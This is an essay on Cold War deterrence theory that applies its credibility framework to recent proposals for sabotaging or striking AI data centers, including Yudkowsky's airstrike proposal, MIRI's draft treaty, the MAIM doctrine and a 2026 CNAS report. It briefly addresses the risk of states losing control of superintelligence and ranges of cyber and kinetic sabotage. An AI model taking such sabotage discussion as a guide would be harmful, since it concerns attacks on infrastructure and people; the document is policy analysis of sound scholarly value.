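The case for strategic ambiguity is that an uncertain response may deter more acts than a defined one. Suppose the United States would fight for only three of ten small islands. If it names the three, China can safely take the other seven. If it names none, and China cannot tell which three it would fight for, taking any island carries a 30 percent chance of war. If war would be 99 times as bad for China as gaining an island would be good, the risk is worth taking only when the chance of war is below 1 percent, so China should leave all ten alone.

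This argument is good as long as China cannot tell which islands matter. But some islands are obviously worth less than others, and China would presumably start with those. Washington kept the limits of its commitment secret in 1958, but the uninhabited islands near Quemoy were clearly an unlikely reason to fight a nuclear war. Once China had taken one without a war, it would have good reason to lower its estimate of the risk of taking the next. A challenger learns more from such probing than from surviving an accidental risk, because he finds out what the other government wants.

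Vagueness can also weaken deterrence on the three islands that the United States would defend. China now thinks the chance of war over them is 30 percent, when it is really 100 percent. A 30 percent chance is still enough to deter an attacker who wants the islands only a little, but perhaps not one who wants them badly. The National Security Council recognized this danger in 1953, when it advised making clear to Moscow which actions would almost certainly lead to general war.

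Dulles's formula was vague about how the United States would respond to an attack and about whether it would respond at all. If the United States will certainly respond but keeps its methods secret, an attacker can't easily prepare for the response or work out how much it will hurt him. Dulles came close to this in an earlier statement, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, that the United States "could and would strike back where it hurts". By 1954 he was promising only a capacity to retaliate, so an enemy could hope that nothing would happen.

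Schelling's criticism applies to doubt about whether there will be a response. The Soviets could guess that the United States would rather not strike back after a small attack, and refusing to commit itself beforehand would tend to confirm their guess. He therefore thought it made sense to keep an enemy guessing only if the enemy was not "guessing about our own motivation". The enemy should instead be unsure whether American leaders could stay out of a war even if they wanted to.

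Powell's model also suggests that ambiguity makes crises more likely, because they arise when the balance of resolve is unclear and ambiguity keeps it unclear. A government that is less resolved than it pretends to be may still prefer ambiguity, because rivals who overestimate its resolve will back down sooner. But it accepts a higher chance of a confrontation that a plain statement might have prevented. In 1958, for example, China began shelling Quemoy while the US government was still deciding what to say.

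Friends can misread a vague commitment too. Washington talked of liberating Eastern Europe without explaining what it would do, and then stayed out when East Germans rebelled in 1953 and Hungarians in 1956. Ambiguity seems most useful to a country whose intentions are hard to guess, and it usually wasn't hard to guess how the United States would respond to a very small challenge.

### Did chance make massive retaliation credible?

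Schelling's theory helps explain why the Soviet Union made less trouble in the 1950s than some critics of massive retaliation expected. Schelling pointed out that, besides the threat Dulles had announced, there was an implicit threat that Soviet moves might set off a war even if the United States didn't intend one. Dulles may therefore have deterred the Soviet Union more than his own doctrine could explain.

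But this does little to justify relying mainly on bombers. A bomber at its base adds almost no risk to a quarrel over an island until someone puts it on alert or orders it to attack. The risk comes mainly from forces close enough to get drawn into the fighting, such as the escorts at Quemoy and the garrison in Berlin. Schelling would keep an enemy uncertain by stationing enough troops in or near a threatened country that even the United States could not be sure of avoiding a fight. This approach required forces that Dulles's policy was cutting.

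Schelling therefore replaced massive retaliation more than he rescued it. His theory still needs the nuclear arsenal, since otherwise a small war could not end in catastrophe. But the president now threatens to join a local fight, which he might well do, rather than to destroy Moscow over it, which he probably would not. The Soviet Union can use the same method. For example, Khrushchev could let East German guards close the roads to Berlin and leave the West to decide whether to send an armored column through them.

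Schelling's threat also exposes both sides to a risk of accidental war in every crisis, whoever backs down. Massive retaliation would not have had this drawback if it had worked as Dulles hoped, because a threat of deliberate retaliation does little harm when the enemy complies. If each crisis carries a 1 percent risk of war, the chance of at least one war in fifty crises is about 40 percent.

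## Flexible response and whether it solved the problem

Schelling's approach needed troops near the places the United States wanted to protect, and the Army had been asking for such troops for years. General Maxwell Taylor retired as Army chief of staff in 1959 and attacked massive retaliation in his book *The Uncertain Trumpet*, published at the start of 1960. He repeated Kaufmann's objection that the doctrine left only general war or retreat, and proposed replacing it with "flexible response", the ability to fight at any level from infiltration to all-out nuclear war. Like the officers who had passed Kaufmann's essay around, Taylor had an institutional reason to want a larger Army. But John F. Kennedy agreed with him, and as president made him his military adviser and then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

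### Kennedy's first defense budget

In *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy (1961) warned that the free world could be "slowly nibbled away at the periphery" however strong its nuclear forces were. Stevenson had used the same image against Dulles seven years earlier. Kennedy wanted any attacker to know that the American response would be "suitable, selective, swift and effective". The attacker might be unsure of its form or place, which Dulles had also left open, but he should have no doubt that it would come.

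Kennedy also rejected "arbitrary budget ceilings", which had been half of Dulles's case for massive retaliation. His requests for conventional forces were still modest. The main items, including transport aircraft, helicopters, rifles, training and a new fighter, came to about $700 million, excluding research. He asked for nearly twice as much, $1.34 billion, for Polaris submarines and their missiles. These were meant to survive a Soviet first strike, so that no attacker could hope to disarm the United States.

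Kennedy promised that the United States would never strike the first blow in a war, but he did not rule out using nuclear weapons first. If conventional forces could not repel a major attack, he said, the country had to be ready to use "whatever weapons are appropriate".

### Berlin and Athens

American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Massive retaliation questioned* calls the Berlin crisis of summer 1961 the first practical test of flexible response. In July Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion and for authority to enlarge the Army from 875,000 to about a million. He said he wanted a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action. The reinforcements he sent to Europe could not have held West Berlin against the Soviet army, but they allowed him to respond to a blockade with a larger force than Eisenhower had planned to use, and to wait longer before deciding whether to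 use nuclear weapons.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, explained the reasoning to NATO ministers at a secret session in Athens in May 1962. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Goodpaster*, an internal note from early 1963, quotes him at length. McNamara said that NATO had introduced battlefield nuclear weapons when the Soviet stockpile was small and the alliance could hope to halt an invasion by using them alone. It could no longer expect to use them without suffering nuclear retaliation. He said that even a local exchange would be terrible for Europe, would probably bring no marked military advantage, and might lead to general war. He called a very limited use to demonstrate resolve a "next-to-last option" and did not think it was likely to work.

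### NATO's three responses

The allies took more than five years to agree on a new strategy. They adopted it in December 1967, the year after France, its strongest opponent, left NATO's military command. NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/3* (1968) put the new strategy into effect, replacing one from 1957, and gave the alliance three possible responses to an attack.

- **Direct defense** means defeating the attack at the level at which the enemy has chosen to fight, by physically stopping him from taking what he wants. This is deterrence by denial. NATO expected it to be mainly conventional against small attacks, but did not rule out nuclear weapons.
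- **Deliberate escalation** means raising the scope or intensity of the fighting, under control where possible, until the enemy decides that his goal is no longer worth the risk. NATO's examples began with opening another front or acting at sea. They went on to defensive nuclear weapons, a nuclear demonstration, and selective nuclear strikes on military targets.
- **General nuclear response** means massive strikes on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities. NATO planned it as the reply to a major nuclear attack.

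In terms of the earlier inequality, V > c + pW, NATO was trying to give itself responses with a smaller c + pW. The numbers below are invented, with W, the loss from major retaliation, set at 1,000.

| Response | Cost of acting (c) | Chance of major retaliation (p) | Expected loss (c + pW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional defense | 3 | 0.1% | 4 |
| Selective nuclear strikes | 20 | 20% | 220 |
| General nuclear response | 50 | 100% | 1,050 |

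If a country would lose 5 by yielding a remote island, only the conventional threat is credible. If it would lose 500 by abandoning a major ally, selective nuclear strikes are credible as well. A general nuclear response isn't worthwhile in either case.

Conventional defense has a low c partly because the government has already paid for the troops. A president who had to raise an army and ship it across an ocean after the attack might face a c of 10, and would give up the island. Dulles saved money in peacetime by keeping fewer divisions, but this raised c in a crisis.

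A successful direct defense also leaves the attacker to decide whether to escalate, which NATO called placing the "burden of escalation" on him. With enough conventional forces, NATO could reverse the danger Kissinger had described, so that Soviet leaders would have to choose between starting a nuclear war and accepting failure.

Deliberate escalation divides one large decision into smaller ones. A leader who would never order a general attack might order a naval action, then a single nuclear demonstration, because each step adds only part of the risk and the enemy may stop after any of them. This is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. NATO planned to begin with direct defense, but held that the threat of escalation was the main deterrent to anything short of a full nuclear attack.

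McNamara also tried to make the highest threat less damaging for the United States to carry out. In *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (McNamara, 1962), he said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim to destroy the enemy's military forces rather than its civilians. The enemy would then have a reason to spare American cities. If this had reduced W from 1,000 to 100, the loss from general nuclear response would have been 50 + 100 = 150, and the threat to use it for a major ally would have been credible. But this depended on Soviet leaders showing the same restraint during a nuclear war. The speech caused an uproar, partly because people feared that a limited nuclear war would be easier to start. McNamara soon played the idea down and spoke instead of "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union even after absorbing a first strike.

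### Would the last option still be believable?

Many Europeans thought that flexible response made the nuclear guarantee less believable. If the United States spent heavily on ways to avoid using nuclear weapons, Soviet leaders might conclude that it would never use them. They could then risk a conventional war. Americans might regard such a war as limited, since it would leave the United States untouched, but it would devastate Germany.

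American officials replied with assurances. The communiqué from Athens, reprinted in NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*, records American and British promises that their strategic forces would deal with threats NATO's own forces could not handle. The ministers agreed to share more information about nuclear weapons. In Paris in December 1962, McNamara told the allies that the United States would maintain and increase its tactical nuclear weapons in Europe. In April 1967, a permanent group of defense ministers began to meet on nuclear planning.

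Smith thought this last promise misrepresented American policy. In April 1961 Kennedy had approved a paper, based on a report by Dean Acheson, that put non-nuclear programs ahead of a nuclear buildup in Europe. According to Smith, officials had since drawn up production schedules and deployment plans to limit the availability of tactical weapons, and nothing had changed after the Paris speech. The allies therefore had some reason for suspicion. In *Implications for NATO of U.S. Controlled Nuclear Response*, Hoag (1963) defended the new approach as credible but recognized that Europeans saw central American control of the weapons as a kind of nuclear withdrawal.

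A better reply is that the guarantee was already in doubt. Kugler (1991) argues in *The Great Strategy Debate* that massive retaliation had rested on American nuclear dominance, which the Soviet Union undermined in the 1960s by acquiring a nuclear force that could survive an attack. Without flexible response, NATO would therefore have relied on a nuclear threat that Soviet leaders had growing reason to doubt, and it would have had no fallback if they did. NATO itself judged in 1967 that Warsaw Pact leaders probably thought they could deter it from all-out nuclear war unless its vital interests were under extreme threat.

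This reply doesn't fully answer the Europeans' objection. As Morgenthau had warned, a president with no conventional option might be tempted to use the bomb, and a Soviet leader has to allow for that. If the president can fight with conventional forces for weeks first, nuclear war on the first day becomes less likely. To deter the same attack, the conventional defense has to make up for the nuclear risk it removes.

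### How large a conventional force?

Few allies wanted to pay for such a defense. According to the State Department's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Missions*, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk both stressed the importance of a conventional buildup at the Paris meeting. McNamara asked the allies to spend another $8.5 billion on it over five years. *Conventional Arms*, a news report on the meeting, noted that NATO still had not met its long-standing goal of 30 combat-ready divisions in central Europe, and that Britain and France were among the allies behind on their pledges. The introduction to *NATO Ministerial Meeting Remarks by Secretary McNamara* (1963) describes him as chiding the Europeans again a year later. Keeping American troops in Europe also sent dollars abroad, which worsened the US balance of payments.

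McNamara's analysts argued that NATO could afford a conventional defense of Europe, and that the belief that it was hopeless had become an excuse for not trying. For years NATO had compared its few divisions with 175 Soviet ones, but many of the Soviet divisions were understrength and all were smaller than American divisions. However, a lower estimate of Soviet strength would not persuade Europeans to pay for a stronger conventional defense if they feared it would weaken the nuclear guarantee.

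Brodie had been an early supporter of preparing for limited war, but he thought the campaign for conventional forces had gone too far. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1966), he argued that Soviet leaders were very unlikely to launch a massive conventional attack on an area full of American nuclear weapons, because they could not count on the war staying conventional, whatever Washington said it preferred. He thought NATO needed enough troops to deal with small incursions and accidents, but that the case for an army able to stop a full-scale Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons was overstated. He also worried that constant talk of avoiding nuclear use would reassure the Soviet leaders NATO wanted to deter.

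Brodie's argument is strong for Europe, where the stakes were high and thousands of nuclear weapons were in the path of an invasion. It does not vindicate massive retaliation, since he still wanted local forces for small challenges. He and McNamara disagreed mostly about how large an attack those forces should be able to defeat. Brodie thought fear of escalation would prevent the larger attacks, while McNamara did not want to rely on that fear. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, but this doesn't show who was right, because both theories predict it.

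### Did the war plans change?

Gavin (2001), in *The Myth of Flexible Response*, argues that American strategy in Europe changed much less in the 1960s than the speeches suggested. Hymans, Long and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable Review*, discuss a version of the argument in his later book. Gavin found that worries about the balance of payments kept the Kennedy administration from committing to a serious conventional defense of Europe. Like Eisenhower, Kennedy relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first, including against Soviet nuclear forces. American and NATO plans still depended on massive nuclear strikes even after the alliance adopted flexible response in 1967. Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the roundtable, writes that the transition was not completed for almost another decade, "if it ever was."

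The number of weapons in Europe supports Gavin. By the late 1960s the United States kept about 7,000 nuclear warheads there, far more than when Kennedy took office, so McNamara's promise in Paris turned out to be truer than Smith expected. But "myth" is too strong if it means nothing changed. The Berlin reinforcements were real, and the transport aircraft and larger Army made a conventional response easier, especially outside Europe.

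If Gavin is right, the peace in Europe after 1961 is poor evidence that flexible response worked, because NATO never fully put it into practice. The peace does not show that massive retaliation worked either, because several hundred thousand American troops stayed in Europe throughout.

### The stability-instability paradox

Glenn Snyder raised a more theoretical problem in his 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". If both superpowers have nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, neither can gain by attacking first, so general nuclear war is unlikely. But if both sides know this, they may feel safer fighting a smaller war. Later writers called this the stability-instability paradox.

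The attacker's calculation can use the same form as the defender's. Suppose he would gain 5 and lose 2 in a conventional attack, and would lose another 1,000 if it led to nuclear war. If the chance of escalation is 1 percent, his expected loss is 2 + 10 = 12, and he should not attack. If a more stable nuclear balance reduces that chance to 0.1 percent, his expected loss is 2 + 1 = 3, and he should attack. A lower risk of escalation therefore makes it easier for the attacker to begin a war as well as for the defender to respond.

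NATO described this danger in its own strategy. If NATO could not deal with every level of attack, the Warsaw Pact might try a limited one "under the umbrella of Soviet strategic nuclear capability". The attacker would seize something quickly and call for negotiations before NATO could react. NATO's remedy was direct defense, which increases the attacker's losses and lowers his chance of keeping what he takes. In the example, if a conventional defense raised his losses from 2 to 6, he should not attack even at the lower risk of escalation.

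But Snyder also noticed that when neither side fears a sudden first strike, both can risk escalating gradually, and that prospect may discourage small attacks. Whether this effect outweighs the opposite one depends on how confident leaders are that they can stop a war from growing.

The usual example is the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and seized heights near Kargil. India drove them back in several weeks of fighting but kept its forces on its own side. Pakistan's leaders may have expected nuclear weapons to limit India's response, as the paradox suggests. But the two countries had already fought three wars without nuclear weapons, so the weapons may not explain why they fought again.

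### Vietnam

Officials in Washington regarded Vietnam as a test of their ability to fight limited wars. Kennedy sent advisers to help South Vietnam against a communist insurgency. In 1965 his successor, Lyndon Johnson, began bombing North Vietnam, and he gradually increased the bombing in the hope that its leaders would stop supporting the insurgency. He also sent ground troops, and by early 1969 more than 540,000 Americans were serving in South Vietnam. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975, two years after American combat troops left.

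The most persuasive lesson that critics of flexible response have drawn from Vietnam is that a government with options for limited war is more likely to use them. Each step was small enough to seem better than giving up, but together the steps were a disaster. A graded threat is believable because the next step requires little sacrifice, and for the same reason it can lead a government into a war that it would have rejected at the start. Vietnam also weakens Kaufmann's remark that a hundred Koreas would be preferable to a nuclear war. He was right about the comparison, but the American public proved unwilling to bear a second Korea.

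The war also showed that an enemy can believe a threat and fight on. North Vietnam's leaders had no reason to doubt that the bombing would continue, because it was already happening. They cared more about unifying the country than Americans cared about preventing it, which in Powell's terms means they had greater resolve. Johnson was also attempting compellence, so the failure of his gradual bombing is weaker evidence about whether graded threats can prevent an attack that has not yet begun.

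The United States carried out its limited threats in Vietnam for years, so the war does not show that such threats lack credibility. It also does not show that massive retaliation would have done better. The insurgency grew in the late 1950s, while massive retaliation was still American doctrine, and Morgenthau had said that atomic bombs could not answer that kind of war. Johnson and his successor, Richard Nixon, had far more nuclear weapons than Eisenhower did in 1954, and neither used them.

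### The highest threat

Despite these objections, a government that can respond at several levels does make its lower-level threats more believable, because it would lose less by carrying them out. Those threats may still fail to deter, since the enemy may want the prize more than it fears the response. Having lower-level options also does little to make the highest threat believable. If the enemy can win at every lower level, the government again has to choose between yielding and an act that would harm it more than yielding would.

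NATO never escaped that choice. Its strategy called for using nuclear weapons if conventional forces could not hold, but NATO itself saw no apparent way to protect the West from catastrophic damage in an all-out nuclear exchange. If an attack was too large for local troops to handle but short of a full-scale invasion, the allies agreed only to consult one another before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

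## Proposals to threaten AI projects with force

Since 2023, several researchers and former officials have discussed using force, or the threat of it, to stop a dangerous AI project. None of their proposals is government policy. The main ones mostly involve sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes on data centers. They do not call for a nuclear attack on a country because it trains an AI model, though some would accept a risk that a strike leads to nuclear war. The proposals differ on what should trigger an attack and who should authorize it. Some recommend a policy, while others partly predict what governments will do anyway.

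### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known proposal in an article for TIME in March 2023. He thought building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone on Earth. He therefore wanted a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

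Yudkowsky wanted countries that had agreed to a moratorium to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. He said they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing human extinction from AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies were willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs.

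Vice reported Yudkowsky's proposal as a preference for nuclear war over advanced AI. Yudkowsky later explained that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He meant that governments should destroy the data center even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. Vice was right about his priorities, but he was proposing that governments risk nuclear war rather than start one.

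Yudkowsky thinks that the loss from letting the project go ahead (V) is larger than the loss from a nuclear war (W). Under the earlier inequality, V > c + pW, a government that agreed with him would strike however likely retaliation was. Most governments do not appear to agree with him, and a threat based on this belief is weak if the other side doubts that the government making the threat shares the belief.

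### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft of the kind of agreement Yudkowsky had in mind. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, and track AI chips so members could check on one another.

The draft treats force as a last resort. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions, trade restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, and there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, a member could take "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. Any such action would have to be necessary and proportionate.

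Such an agreement could make the threat of force more believable. Foreign objections, like Attlee's over Korea, are part of c, the cost of using force. Governments that had accepted the rule in advance would have less reason to object when someone enforced it, and the target would have had fair warning.

But a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike would target a country outside the agreement, and MIRI's draft also allows action against non-members. The UN Charter permits force in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and the United States and China, the countries most able to build superintelligence, can both veto the Council's decisions. The treaty would therefore provide clear legal grounds for using force against either country only if that country had already signed it.

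### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Eight months before MIRI's draft, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a voluntary moratorium would not work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They thought militaries would want the capabilities that a moratorium was supposed to stop, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Without "the threat of force", they wrote, governments would break their treaties.

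They also rejected an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They argued that China could easily find the project's facility by satellite and would not wait to see whether the United States gained control over China or lost control of its own AI.

In "Superintelligence Strategy," the same reasoning leads to the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival whether or not it can control the system, so the rivals have reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. The paper argues that a country expecting sabotage will not try for a monopoly.

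Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is first of all a prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "the default regime" and think it already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers. On their account, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its AI project poses an unacceptable risk. Governments don't have to negotiate a treaty or even announce a doctrine, as long as they understand their situation.

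But they also recommend policies to maintain it. Governments should make clear which hostile acts they consider more serious, prepare more cyberattacks on AI projects, and build data centers away from cities. They should reach an understanding not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Governments should also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out some of these inspections without revealing trade secrets.

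The prediction is in some tension with the recommendations, because governments have less need to prepare and explain the threat if it is already believable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that nuclear deterrence also arose without a plan and still needed upkeep. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much deterrence exists today and how much would exist only if governments followed the recommendations.

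It is hard to tell from the record so far whether states would carry out threats against rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often have unpredictable results even without bugs, which would help disguise sabotage. If a large project fails, outsiders may therefore not know whether a rival caused it. A lack of failures would also be ambiguous, because rivals may have been unwilling to act or not yet alarmed enough.

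Their historical examples give the prediction little support. They mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Leaders can evidently regard a rival's new weapon as a grave danger and still decide not to attack.

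The force in MAIM ranges from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to kinetic strikes, which are physical attacks with missiles, bombs or drones. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic strikes are "likely unnecessary". But they expect that in dire circumstances states might turn to "broader hostilities" or threaten assets unrelated to AI.

### The CNAS report

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what the United States and China might do.

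He recommends that the government rehearse when and how it "might intervene" to keep China from reaching AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress toward AGI. Neither the summary nor the list of recommendations mentions bombing, and "intervene" could mean almost anything from diplomacy to war.

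Journalists quote the report's more alarming sentences. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". In TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes calls missile and bomb attacks the final option, which would "carry the most escalation risk". Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, adds his warning that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have not crossed before.

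These quotations are probably accurate, but the three articles should not count as three independent sources. Wilkins and TechRadar both credit the South China Morning Post with the story, and the Bulgarian article closely resembles Wilkins's.

Stokes made some of the most widely repeated remarks aloud, at an online event on September 3. He said American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to how policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons and worked backwards from the science to the policy. Dir.bg presents the comparison alongside the written passages, so a reader could easily mistake it for part of the report.

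Some of the coverage also made Stokes sound more definite than he was. According to Wilkins, Stokes wrote that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems. TechRadar reported this as a claim that the United States should do so. Stokes did treat strikes on Chinese data centers as a serious option, including preventive strikes before China had AGI, but he recommended that the government study when and how to intervene, not that it carry out or threaten a strike.

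A private exercise does not deter anyone. Chinese leaders would have to learn what the United States had decided, and believe it. The National Security Council's secret 1953 decision on nuclear weapons had the same limitation.

Stokes also sees less at stake than Hendrycks and colleagues do. He argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. If he is right, the United States would lose less if China built AGI first, and a threat to bomb China to prevent that would be harder to believe.

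### Reactions in China and the United States

A commentary in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. Neither the commentary nor Stokes's report was an official statement by the Chinese or American government.

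But the newspaper's writers did not regard CNAS as an ordinary private group. They noted that Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, helped found it, and they suggested that its ideas might one day become official policy. If Chinese leaders judge American intentions partly from public opinion, as Kaufmann expected Soviet leaders to do, a think tank can make an American attack seem more likely to them even when the US government has made no decision.

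华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language site in Canada, acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a government decision but argues that it still poisons the atmosphere. According to the article, China's position is that humans must keep control of military AI and countries should not turn technology into a contest between blocs.

The same article quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who warned that strikes on Chinese data centers could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He thought that attacking them over how China might use them in the future would be the height of recklessness. Like some of Dulles's critics, he objects to the danger of the act, not to the credibility of the threat. A reputation for recklessness may make a government's threats more credible.

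Dir.bg complained that the report did not address how China would respond to a bombing. That seems unfair, since Stokes reportedly said that agencies planning a strike would have to consider the risk of a general war.

TechRadar asked why China may not bomb American data centers if the United States may bomb Chinese ones because China might misuse AGI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the United States is several months ahead in the most advanced models. A general rule that allowed attacks on whichever country was closest to AGI would therefore expose American data centers first. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this symmetry and for that reason advise Washington against a Manhattan Project for AGI. The exercise Stokes recommends, by contrast, is about stopping China.

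Meanwhile, according to CNAS, the two governments' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

### How the proposals compare with massive retaliation

| Proposal | Greatest force | Trigger | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive retaliation, 1954 | Probably nuclear, at places of American choosing | Communist attack of unstated size | The United States, which later promised to consult allies |
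| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Airstrike on a data center, even at some risk of nuclear war | A country outside the moratorium builds a GPU cluster | Countries in the moratorium |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Usually sabotage; in dire cases, broader hostilities | Any rival thinks a project poses an unacceptable risk | Each state for itself |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Military action against AI hardware, as a last resort | Credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence | Members, under a treaty |
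| CNAS, 2026 | Conventional strikes, as an option to study | China is close to AGI or has it | The United States |

Only the most extreme part of MAIM closely resembles what Dulles announced. A government that responded to a training run by threatening its rival's other assets would be choosing its own place and means of retaliation, and the damage might have little to do with the offense. The other proposals direct force at the project itself. An airstrike on one facility might not stop the project, but it is a much smaller act than a nuclear attack on a country.

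But even a small strike can carry a large risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government would lose 100 if its rival finished the project and 1,000 in a major war.

| Response | Cost of acting (c) | Chance of major retaliation (p) | Expected loss (c + pW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 1 | 0.5% | 6 |
| Airstrike on a data center, if the rival is likely to hold back | 5 | 5% | 55 |
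| The same airstrike, if the rival is more likely to hit back | 5 | 20% | 205 |
| Massive nuclear attack | 50 | 100% | 1,050 |

On these numbers, the threat of sabotage is credible, the threat of a massive nuclear attack is not, and the threat of an airstrike is credible only if p is below 9.5 percent. A strike on a country without nuclear weapons might easily meet that condition, but nobody knows whether a strike on China would. Kaufmann's objection therefore applies to the airstrike proposals in a weaker form, because an airstrike is more proportionate to the challenge than the retaliation Dulles threatened, though it could lead to the same war.

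Some of the proposals are also as vague as Dulles was about what would provoke an attack, since they let a rival decide what counts as an "unacceptable risk." Yudkowsky's trigger is more definite, because governments can at least look for a large data center, but it comes long before anyone has built a dangerous AI. A government that does not share his fears would consider the offense minor.

### The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf

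Attacks on data centers have already happened. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East, including data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that it struck in March. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the attacks hit three Amazon sites.

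The effects of the strikes are uncertain. TechRadar claims that they knocked American military systems offline, but The Intercept (2026) reports that nobody knows whether they hindered American, Israeli or allied forces, or even whether the sites served military customers, civilian customers or both. *Clouds of war*, an analysis by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that military and civilian users often share data centers. An attack meant for an army could therefore cut off services to hospitals or banks. UNIDIR also notes that companies did not design these buildings to withstand military attack, and that the largest are often the size of small cities, which makes them hard to hide and very expensive to protect.

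The Gulf strikes are good evidence that a country with fairly cheap weapons can hit a data center, which is a matter of capability in Kaufmann's terms. They are much weaker evidence that a government would attack a data center in a nuclear-armed country during peacetime.

American and Israeli forces were already attacking Iran when it struck Amazon's buildings, so the strikes probably added little to the risk of major retaliation (p). The two countries where the buildings stood had no nuclear weapons. But an American strike on a Chinese data center in peacetime would start the fighting, so the president would have to weigh the full risk of the war that might follow.

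Iran also seems to have had a different aim. It was retaliating for an attack on its own territory and had not warned Amazon to stop training an AI model, so the strikes don't show whether such a warning would have worked.

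## Stopping a project compared with punishing a country

Unlike Iran, a government that bombed a data center to stop a training run would gain something more useful than revenge. Its threat might therefore be easier to believe than Dulles's threat of massive retaliation.

### Denial and punishment

Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in a 1959 research paper. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) offered a theory to help governments balance preventing an attack against coping with one. For Snyder, denial meant keeping an enemy from taking territory, and punishment usually meant nuclear weapons. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a lecture on nuclear strategy, defines denial more broadly, as convincing an enemy that he cannot succeed with anything like acceptable losses. By that definition, even an army that would eventually lose can deter by denial, if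 the enemy would suffer too many losses in beating it.

Denial lowers the attacker's estimate of his chance of winning (q), and punishment raises the loss he expects whether or not he wins (C). If he would gain B by winning, he should attack only if qB is greater than C.

A government is also less likely to carry out a threat of punishment than one of denial, according to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, in a table based on the 1959 paper. Punishment would do more damage, but the attacker finds that damage harder to estimate. Yamashita attributes the defender's hesitation to what amounts to self-deterrence.

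Massive retaliation would also have come too late to save the territory under attack. If China had captured Quemoy in 1958, American bombers could have destroyed Shanghai, but that would not have removed the Chinese troops from the island. The bombing might still have protected the United States' reputation or frightened China into withdrawing. The earlier inequality, V > c + pW, therefore favors Dulles's policy, because it counts everything the United States would lose by yielding as something that force would save.

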